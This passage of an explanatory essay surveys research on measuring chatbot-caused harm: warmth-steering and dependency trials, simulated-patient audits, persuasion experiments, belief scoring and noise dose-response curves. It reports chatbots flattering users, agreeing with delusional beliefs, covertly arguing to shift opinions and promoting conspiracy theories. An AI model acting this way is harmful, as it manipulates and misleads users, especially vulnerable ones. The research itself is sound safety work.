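After the last session, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44 percent did so. At λ = −1, the coldest setting, 15.8 percent of those who said goodbye felt more negative toward the AI afterward, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other doses. Someone who wanted to limit both attachment and unpleasant farewells would have to exclude the middle and the bottom of the scale, respectively.

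The five doses were half a unit apart, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5.

### The missing unit

An acceleration of 74 g is the same in any car, but a λ of 0.5 means adding half of one particular vector at layer 31 of one particular model. The number has no meaning in another model, which has different layers and activations.

Kirk and colleagues tried to put other models on the same scale as the steered Llama. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had another AI model score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. They scored the steered Llama in the same way, so they could convert any model's score into a value of λ. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of 0.28. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year, and if that trend continued, typical models would soon be near the value of λ that had the largest effects.

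This conversion is a reasonable start, but it relies on single replies, while the people in the trial had about 20 conversations. Two models with the same score may also differ in other ways. Steering Llama toward relationships also made it more sycophantic, or readier to agree with users and flatter them, raising its score on sycophancy tests from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. People given a warmer model may therefore also have been flattered more, and the trial can't show whether warmth or flattery attached them to the AI. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a similar problem, since training five models to be warmer also raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points.

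There is also no rule for combining strength with time. The HIC formula does this for blows, so engineers can compare a short, hard one with a longer, softer one. For conversations, Kirk and colleagues tested only a single session and a month of sessions, and they didn't randomly assign people between the two. The single session had no detectable effect on the wish for AI company a month later, but the month of sessions had one. Nobody knows what ten sessions would do, or whether an hour at strength 0.25 has the same effect as half an hour at 0.5.

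The effect of a conversation seems to depend partly on what the person wanted, whereas a blow to the head does much the same damage whether or not they asked for it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. The AI got better ratings than the human only from people who had chosen it. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a human.

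### Attachment and illness

Feeling sad that a conversation is over is not an injury, since people also feel sad when a good holiday ends. To look for something closer to injury, Kirk and colleagues gave participants short standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

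The warm and cold groups ended with about the same emotional and social health. The differences were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People who had discussed emotional topics ended 0.06 standard deviations below those who had debated policy. But they were no worse off than people who had a single conversation, while the policy debaters were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused damage, with the caveat that the two studies recruited separate groups.

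The most quotable result is that for every 23 people who talk to a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person develops a pattern of dependency. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

A value of 23 means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25 percent of the warm group and 21 percent of the cold group showed the pattern. The value fell to 11 when people who had both a warm AI and emotional topics were compared with people who had neither.

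The formula is the standard one for side effects of drugs, but here a person counted as harmed if her liking for the AI fell over the month and her sadness at the end of each week rose, both by any amount. Sadness was rising in every group, so a slight loss of interest was often enough. Of all participants, 23 percent met this definition, and nobody was given a diagnosis. The comparison is also with a cold AI, so the figure doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

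The lack of an average effect on health does not rule out rare, severe harm. About 800 people had one of the two warm versions. Even if none of them had fallen seriously ill, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 270 by the usual statistical rule of thumb, or about 3,700 people per million users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, a group of 800 would contain about one such person. Kirk and colleagues point out that they studied the general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest a more dangerous route for vulnerable users.

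### When users choose the dose

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants were asked to talk with the chatbot for at least a few minutes a day, but could talk for longer. OpenAI's analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found that those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialized less.

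Participants chose how long they talked to the chatbot, which complicates using time as the unit of exposure, even though minutes are the same for every model. The chatbot may have made heavy users lonely, lonely people may have talked to it more, or a breakup may have caused both. The data show how lonely people are when they choose to spend an hour a day with a chatbot, but a specification needs an estimate of how lonely the same people would be if that hour were imposed on them or taken away.

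Adjusting for time doesn't solve the problem. Among people with similar total use, those who had a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than those who had text. But voice itself may have changed how long people talked. If so, people who typed for an hour a day may differ from people who spoke for an hour a day, and comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment. The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so any dependence that developed within days became part of the baseline. The trial can still show the effect of the features that the researchers assigned. In a later analysis of the same trial, Shi and colleagues found that people's preferences moved toward AI and away from humans only when the conversations were personal.

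In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems for three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had no AI. Those with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though both groups spent about as much time with other people. The effect is small, but it comes from a randomized comparison.

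Agreeable, neutral and challenging are ordered categories, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not a dose-response curve. Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels and pick one to continue with, and 54.6 percent picked the agreeable one. If users can choose their own dose, many may pick the one that leaves them less satisfied with their friends.

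### Simulated patients

Kirk and colleagues' participants, like the volunteers in crash research, could receive only mild doses, because no ethics committee would let researchers raise the dose until people became psychotic or suicidal. The researchers gave participants a button for reporting harm during every conversation, debriefed them weekly, and told them at the end what the experiment had been about.

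Crash researchers also use cadavers and animals, but these are little help in studying psychological harm from text, because cadavers have no mental states and animals can't read. Accounts from people who say a chatbot harmed them or a relative are similar to reconstructions of real accidents. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 of them, but nobody controlled the exposure in those cases. The remaining option is to use the equivalent of crash-test dummies, and several groups now do this with language models that play patients.

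The largest such test is SIM-VAIL, presented in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. An AI model played each of the 30 resulting patients in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 conversations in all. Each conversation had at most ten turns, with one message and one reply per turn. Another AI model, the judge, graded every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior and for more specific failings, such as encouraging dependence.

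Concern rose as the conversations went on, and faster for simulated patients with mania or psychosis than for the others. Typically, a user says he believes that his neighbors are spying on him, and the chatbot responds sympathetically. He feels understood and offers a more elaborate theory, and the chatbot agrees with that too. For users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, reassurance can be a problem because it calms them for a while but teaches them to ask again. Overall, newer chatbots did better than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models.

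If the same reply can comfort one user and reinforce another's delusion, it has no single dose-response curve. Crash researchers also need several curves, since a child's neck is weaker than an adult's, but car designers can tell children from adults by size. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know which users are prone to mania. A conservative specification would treat all users as if they were the most vulnerable, and would probably forbid many ordinary kind replies.

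The rise over turns also affects how a verifier adds up risk. If the chance of a harmful reply is 0.1 percent on the first turn and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each turn, the chances over ten turns add up to 5.5 percent. Testing only first replies and multiplying by ten would give 1 percent.

The formal definitions of harm depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe in a real person but researchers can test by rerunning a simulated patient. A referee for *Nature Medicine* objected that the chatbots might be escalating regardless of what the user did. For the published version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the researchers went back to the first seriously concerning reply in about 500 conversations, replaced it with a safer one, and continued each conversation from there. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower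 than in the original conversation, and its reply five turns later scored 0.42 points lower. One bad reply therefore seems to make later ones worse, although it accounts for only part of the problem.

### Can two examiners agree?

Crash-test dummies have to pass calibration tests. As a similar check on SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated some of the exchanges without seeing the judge's scores. They found the simulated messages fairly realistic, with an average rating of 4.14 out of 5. Their ratings of the chatbots' replies had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and only 0.41 with one another's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but this is a low standard because they disagreed so much about what is concerning. A referee had also pointed out that the scale defined only its two ends, so the meaning of a middle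 score such as 5 was unclear.

Clearer definitions seem to help raters agree. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, which covers only how a chatbot responds to users at risk of suicide. Raters judge whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly and points the user to human help, and they answer two further questions about its tone and limits. They choose from defined categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Six clinicians were trained and calibrated, and three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

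These figures use a different statistic from the SIM-VAIL correlations, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The clinicians and most of the researchers worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. The agreement is still respectable, and other laboratories can repeat the test because the code is public.

The results are less impressive for severe cases. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one saw best practice where the other saw high potential for harm. The AI judge missed 15 to 23 percent of the cases that the clinicians' consensus put in the worst category, depending on the model used. Clinicians also found the simulated patients only moderately convincing, rating the realism of their communication 2.9 out of 5.

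VERA-MH grades what the chatbot does. More than half of the clinicians' ratings of whether it asked about suicidal thoughts or immediate safety were in the worst category, usually because it never asked. Clinical guidelines give good reasons to think that asking helps, so requiring it is sensible, just as a car regulator could sensibly require seat belts without knowing how many lives each one saves. But a verifier can't calculate a probability of death from that requirement.

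### What a transcript leaves out

Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, object that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. A calm user and a user close to a crisis can write similar sentences. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while others whose speech seems quite detached from reality may be no danger to anyone. A user can also deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything alarming, if talking to it all night keeps her from sleeping and seeing friends.

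Test conversations are also short, commonly 5 to 12 turns, while harmful ones in real life often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In OpenAI's own 40-turn test, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers about self-harm as the conversation grew longer, although the October version held up better. The SIM-VAIL researchers accept that a limited set of short simulations can miss dangerous cases, and describe their results as a lower bound on the risk. Such results cannot establish a guarantee of the form P(H > h) ≤ p, which requires an upper bound.

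Morrin and colleagues also question the obvious safeguard of having the chatbot end the conversation when suicide comes up. Research on psychotherapy associates abrupt endings with worse outcomes. This is a reason to doubt that refusing to continue is a safe fallback the way braking is for a robot arm, though the research isn't evidence about chatbots.

The gap that the objection exposes can be written as a formula. For any audit that gives conversations a score s,

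P(injury) = Σ P(injury | s) × P(s)

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Simulated patients help to estimate P(s), the share of conversations with each score, as a dummy helps to estimate the HIC in a crash. The other factor, P(injury | s), is the injury curve, and for conversations nobody has it. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's conversations score 7 or more, and only those are dangerous. If one in 100 of them sets off a serious episode, the risk per conversation is 1 in 5,000. If one in 100,000 does, the risk is 1 in 5 million. The audit would give the same result in both cases.

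Researchers have to follow people to find the missing curve. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking users after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, then recording how they sleep that night. They also propose letting patients donate transcripts, which researchers could link to hospital records with consent, and running a supervised experiment that compares chatbot settings, such as different degrees of sycophancy.

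Such an experiment could go further than earlier trials if it only reduced the chatbot's warmth. A company whose chatbot is already fairly warm could give a random share of willing users a cooler version and compare how many in each group fall ill. No one would get a warmer chatbot than before, although the farewells at λ = −1 suggest that the cool version shouldn't be too cold. The trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in serious episodes from 1 in 1,000 users to 1 in 2,000. That is far more than any of these research teams recruited, but a small fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

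## Persuasion experiments: harm to belief

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on far more people than they have AI companionship. Moving someone's opinion on a tax by a few points raises fewer ethical problems than risking their mental health, and a session can take just ten minutes. The experiments measure how far people's opinions moved, which isn't necessarily harm, since people can move toward the truth as well as away from it.

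### Eight weeks against one conversation

The time people spend with a persuasive chatbot is a poor measure of their exposure to it, though it is the simplest one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) shows why, using an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

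Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the corresponding shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

A regulator who capped exposure in weeks would have restricted the wrong chatbot. Eight weeks is a duration, not a dose, because a user who never mentions the economy gets no arguments about it. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) avoids this problem by measuring the blow and ignoring the length of the drive. The equivalent here would be to count only the persuasive exchanges, but then the count has to allow for forgetting:

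D(t) = Σ dᵢ × w(t − tᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the strength of the conversation at time tᵢ, and w is the share of its effect that remains after a given interval. Toxicologists use sums like this for substances that the body clears slowly.

For persuasion, w is known only at a couple of points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, less than 2 percent would be left after five months. But in a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size, after five to ten months. The models and issues differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. No participant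 had repeated conversations about the same issue within one study, so it is also unknown whether a second conversation adds as much as the first.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. That is reasonable for a chatbot that waits for the subject to come up, but one that raised the subject itself could deliver many more arguments.

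### Counting claims

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) come closer to a usable dose. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the policy again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

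| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with neutral chat | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had picked the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. An ordinary AI reply was 294 words long and appeared almost at once, while debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

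The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. That is about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

Unlike the λ that sets a companion chatbot's warmth, a claim is a unit that can be used across different models, and even for people. Claims are also reasonably easy to count. In the 2025 experiments, which had 76,977 participants, an AI model's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the 25 claims that separate the slow AI from the fast one should have been worth 7.5 points, so each extra claim seems to add less as the number of claims grows.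 The slow AI also differed in speed and length, so claims may not be the whole cause.

The more recent *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) at first seems to contradict this. In the study, an AI argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their average confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. But an AI told to be brief did no worse than the original, though its replies were half as long and it made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26.

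However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. If the curve for policy opinions also applied to conspiracy theories, losing those claims would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, too little for the experiment to detect.

The dose-response relation between claims and persuasion is therefore fairly good, but it does not measure harm to belief. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had made things up.

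In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models raised belief when they argued for a theory and lowered it when they argued against one. Telling a model to use only accurate information sharply reduced how well it promoted the theories.

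If the concern is harm, the number of false claims is a better measure than the total number of claims. In the 2025 experiments, an average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims, roughly seven times the average. A developer could measure and limit that number, though it measures what the AI wrote rather than what anyone came to believe.

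### Repetition

The closest thing to a dose-response curve for false belief comes from an effect that has nothing to do with AI. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia, such as that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days, and varied how often each statement appeared. A week later, participants rated the statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The second of their two experiments, with 57 people, gave these averages:

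| Times seen | Truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

All the statements were true, partly because the researchers didn't want anyone to leave with false beliefs. So the experiment shows how repetition raises belief in true statements, and other work is needed to extend the result to falsehoods. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* reports that repetition raises belief in both true and false statements, including implausible ones.

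Research on the illusory truth effect, in which people rate repeated statements as truer, comes close to having all four ingredients: repetitions that anyone can count, an effect that many laboratories have reproduced, a graded outcome and a curve. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, found the effect at every delay they tested, from a few minutes to a month. But the rating scale is ordinal, like the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), and the curve gives an average rating rather than the probability that someone will believe a falsehood.

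The shape of the curve also makes it hard to set a safety limit. A small blow to the head does almost no harm, so the law can permit small blows. But half of the rise in the table comes from the first showing, and going from 9 showings to 27 adds only 0.09. Limiting an AI to nine repetitions of a falsehood would achieve very little compared with banning the falsehood entirely.

Experiments with trivia also don't tell us much about arguments. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about small loans up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more familiar, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A chatbot that keeps returning to the same point might get the same reaction.

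### Scoring a belief against the truth

For questions with a known answer, there is a formal measure of how wrong a belief is. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts:

Brier score = (p − x)²

The Brier score of a belief is (p − x)², where p is the person's confidence that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. If a chatbot lowers someone's confidence in a true statement from 0.7 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.09 to 0.49, so the epistemic harm is the increase, 0.40.

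The formula gives people their best expected score, which is the lowest, when they report their true confidence. Someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance of rain can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and 0.30 by claiming to be certain of rain. This matters because researchers can only learn a person's confidence by asking.

Costello and colleagues already record belief as confidence from 0 to 100 percent. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average confidence in a conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 percent. For someone with exactly those confidence levels, the squared-error score, where lower is better, improves from 0.65 to 0.43 if the theory is false. If the theory is one of the few that turn out to be true, the same conversation worsens the score from 0.04 to 0.12, and only in that case is the persuasion a harm.

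The score has the form a safety proof needs. A specification could require that the score rise by more than 0.4 on any question from a fixed list for at most one user in 1,000. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial would need about 3,000 users with no failures to support this with 95 percent confidence. A control group of people who talked to nobody would provide the baseline.

Someone still has to choose the formula, since the logarithmic score, −ln(p) for a true statement, rewards honesty just as the Brier score does. Suppose one person's confidence in a true statement drops from 0.9 to 0.55, and another's drops from 0.1 to 0.01. By the Brier score, the first person suffers slightly more harm (0.19 against 0.17). By the logarithmic score, the second suffers almost five times as much (2.3 against 0.49). The choice depends on how much worse it is to be nearly certain of a falsehood than merely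 to doubt the truth, which is a question about utilities.

The list also needs weights, because the formula counts a harmless mistake about giraffes the same as a mistake about the dose of a medicine, which can kill.

### Where the score stops working

Most of the persuasion experiments are about policies, and many of these have no x to put in the formula. Whether a country should raise a tax depends partly on facts, such as how much revenue the tax would bring in, and partly on what people value. An AI that moves voters by 12.9 points on the tax may have changed their values without giving them any false beliefs. The score can't measure that change, for the same reason that the formal definitions of harm have trouble with changed preferences.

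True statements can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a user that three patients had a stroke while taking a certain drug. Her confidence in that statement goes from 0.5 to 1, which improves her score on it by 0.25. But she also becomes more confident that the drug causes strokes, from 0.2 to 0.6. If it doesn't, her score on that question gets worse by 0.32. An auditor who asks only about the statements in the conversation would record a benefit. To catch the harm, the auditor would also have to ask what people infer, and nobody can list every inference in advance.

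A subtler problem is that a person can have accurate beliefs and no judgment of her own. If an AI is right about 99 questions in 100 and she copies its answers with full confidence, her average score is 0.01, where lower is better. On her own, she might be right 80 percent of the time with 80 percent confidence, for an average of 0.16. By this measure she is much better off copying the AI, and she may well be, until the AI changes or someone tampers with it.

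The score also ignores whether people in a population make the same mistakes. If a million voters are each confidently wrong on one question in 100, and their errors are independent, about 10,000 of them are wrong on any given question and the others can correct them. If they all copy the same AI, they are all wrong on the same questions, and none of them can correct the others. The average score is 0.01 in both cases. A measure of harm to public debate would have to include how much people's errors overlap, which researchers could estimate by asking many people the same questions.

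### What definitions of manipulation add

One response is to look at how the influence worked instead of at the resulting belief. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, draws the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks manipulation down into incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

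An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward in training. For example, a video recommender rewarded for keeping people watching may have an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. An auditor with access to the training process could look for incentives without questioning any users. But a system doesn't necessarily act on an incentive, so finding one is only a reason to test for manipulation.

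Intent is harder to formalize. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses a definition that doesn't require a humanlike mind: a system intends a behavior if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. This distinguishes a chatbot that flatters by accident from one that flatters systematically to get a result. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that intent is difficult to prove and suggests inferring it from the designer's aims or from foreseeable effects, as in negligence. Inferring it from foreseeable effects makes intent depend on measured effects again.

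Covertness would apply to contested values, because a chatbot can hide what it is doing whether or not a question has a true answer. Franklin and colleagues call covertness a good proxy for manipulation, with exceptions, but it is a poor guide to how much people's opinions move. In the eight-week trial, the covert chatbot had by far the smaller effect, and when Costello and colleagues warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, the warning made no detectable difference. Testers could measure covertness by asking users afterward what the chatbot had been trying to make them think and comparing the answers with its instructions. Harm, the remaining part, can't be used to define epistemic harm without circularity.

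### Could two teams check a developer's threshold?

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the abilities that would make the company take extra precautions with a model. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in specified high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A few months earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the categories its own framework tracks, leaving it to usage policies and other measures.

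DeepMind's wording rightly includes behavior as well as belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Two teams could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders if one tested beliefs and the other tested actions.

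"Substantially" has no number attached. Suppose both teams agreed that it meant 10 percentage points. They would still have to make choices that could decide the result:

| Choice | One team's result | The other team's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation, or eight weeks of covert argument | 21 | 1 | Velez and colleagues |
| Measuring at once, or months later | 12.9 | 1.9 | Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues |
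| Telling the AI to use facts, or only to be persuasive | 10.6 | 8.3 | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues |
| Testing people who disagreed at first, or everyone | 15.2 | 9.4 | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues |

In every row, one team would find that the model crosses the line and the other that it doesn't. Published results disagree in much the same way. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of seven earlier studies in which results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that researchers also disagree about whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them much more persuasive.

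Car safety had the same problem, and regulators solved it by prescribing the test in detail, including the height from which a technician drops the dummy's head. A persuasion test could likewise specify the issues discussed, the instructions to the AI, the length of the conversation, the type of participant and the day of the follow-up. There is some evidence that this would work, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran essentially the same test in three studies and found no meaningful differences between the results.

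With about 1,000 conversations per group, their margins of error were around 1.5 points, so two teams running experiments of that size would usually get results within about 2 points of each other. They would agree about a model with a true effect of 13 points but might well disagree about one with an effect of 10.5. That level of agreement would be respectable for a safety test, although both teams would still be measuring persuasion.

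Whether an effect meets the threshold's requirement of severe harm would remain a matter of judgment. Suppose two teams both measure an immediate effect of 12.9 points that later falls to 1.9, and each estimates how much it could shift an election. One team assumes that a campaign could get 1 percent of voters to talk to the AI months before the vote, so the effect has time to fade. The other assumes 30 percent on the eve of the vote. If opinions turned into votes one for one, the first team would expect a shift of 0.02 points and the second a shift of 3.9, enough to decide a close race.

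## Population studies and case reports

Researchers can assign people to a ten-minute argument with a chatbot, but not to a decade of living beside a motorway, the loss of a job, or a year of confiding in an AI while their mental health gets worse. To study exposures they can't assign, they have to compare people whose lives already differ, so some of the difference in harm will have other causes.

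### Noise and annoyance

Traffic noise has a dose-response curve for a psychological outcome, annoyance. The dose is the average sound level outside a home over 24 hours, in decibels (dB). Engineers add 5 dB to evening noise and 10 dB to night noise before averaging, because people are more sensitive at those times. To measure the response, researchers ask residents how much the noise has bothered, disturbed or annoyed them at home over the last 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 10. They usually count answers of 8 or higher as "highly annoyed".

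Guski, Schreckenberg and Schuemer (2017), in *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*, pooled 25 surveys of road traffic noise with about 34,000 respondents. If L is the average noise level, their curve is:

highly annoyed (%) = 78.9270 − 3.1162 × L + 0.0342 × L²

The road traffic limit in WHO Europe's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) comes from this curve. A panel of experts decided that the risks worth preventing were 10 percent of people being highly annoyed and a 5 percent rise in new cases of heart disease. Annoyance reaches its threshold at 53.3 dB and heart disease at 59.3 dB. The panel rounded the lower figure to 53 dB, so the limit is based on annoyance. It counted annoyance as a health outcome because the WHO's constitution defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being.

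A safety proof could use this limit, for example for an AI system that routes delivery trucks through a city. The world model can predict the noise on each street, so a verifier could prove that the average stays below 53 dB. The curve turns that into a bound of about 10 percent of residents highly annoyed, without any model of what they are thinking.

Noise annoyance therefore shows that a harm can have a usable dose-response curve without being bodily. But the dose is still physical, and the sound level is the same for a compliment and an insult spoken at the same volume.

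### Why the curves disagree

In the surveys that Guski and colleagues pooled, the share of respondents highly annoyed by noise at 65 dB ranged from 0.78 percent in Thai Nguyen, Vietnam, to 56.41 percent in the Inn valley in Austria. Sound echoes off the slopes of Alpine valleys, and people there have argued for years about trucks crossing the mountains. Three of the five Alpine surveys also used a looser definition of "highly annoyed". In Asia, many respondents lived in air-conditioned homes. Guski and colleagues therefore calculated a second curve without the Alpine and Asian surveys, using the remaining ten, all from flatter parts of Europe.

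| Noise level | Highly annoyed, all 25 surveys | Highly annoyed, 10 European lowland surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 45 dB | 8% | 4% |
| 55 dB | 11% | 6% |
| 65 dB | 21% | 19% |
| 70 dB | 28% | 29% |

The second curve reaches 10 percent at about 59 dB instead of 53. If the mix of vehicles and their speed stay the same, the higher limit allows more than three times as much traffic.

Gjestland (2020), in *On the Temporal Stability of People's Annoyance with Road Traffic Noise*, disputes the WHO's limit. He reanalyzed 61 surveys from 1969 to 2014 and found that, on average, 10 percent of people were highly annoyed at about 60 dB. Only eight of the surveys reached 10 percent at 53 dB or less. He also objects to fitting a quadratic formula, because its curve has a lowest point, while annoyance should only rise with noise. Both of Guski and colleagues' formulas predict more annoyance at 40 dB than at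 45, so an AI system that used them to minimize annoyance might add noise to a quiet street.

Gjestland prefers a curve whose shape is fixed in advance and which differs between communities only in one number, T, the noise level at which half the residents would be highly annoyed:

highly annoyed (%) = 100 × exp(−1 / (10^((L − T + 5.3)/10))^0.3)

In his surveys, T ranged from about 69 to 92 dB. At 65 dB, the formula gives about 40 percent highly annoyed in the least tolerant community and 1 percent in the most tolerant. A cautious regulator could use the least tolerant community's curve, much as a chatbot developer could treat every user as if they were the most vulnerable.

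At 55 dB, Guski and colleagues' curve for aircraft noise gives about 27 percent of people highly annoyed, compared with 11 percent for road traffic. Airports that had recently opened a runway, or where people were arguing about expansion, mostly had more annoyed neighbors than other airports at the same noise level. If roads work the same way, an AI that suddenly sends trucks down a quiet street could annoy more people than the curve predicts. Noise level accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in individual answers about road traffic, so the curve is much better at predicting the share of a neighborhood that is highly annoyed than the answer of a particular resident.

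Researchers disagree about whether people have become less tolerant of noise over the decades. Guski and colleagues think annoyance with aircraft has risen, but Gjestland found no trend for road traffic in 45 years. *Measuring Community Response to Noise* attributes most apparent increases to changes in how researchers ask the question and analyze the answers. *Noise Annoyance and Sleep Disturbance Due to Road Traffic and Railway Noise*, a newer German study, shows how large such effects might be. Its curve reaches 10 percent highly annoyed at only 35 dB, partly because it defines "highly annoyed" more broadly.

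### Bodily harm without experiments

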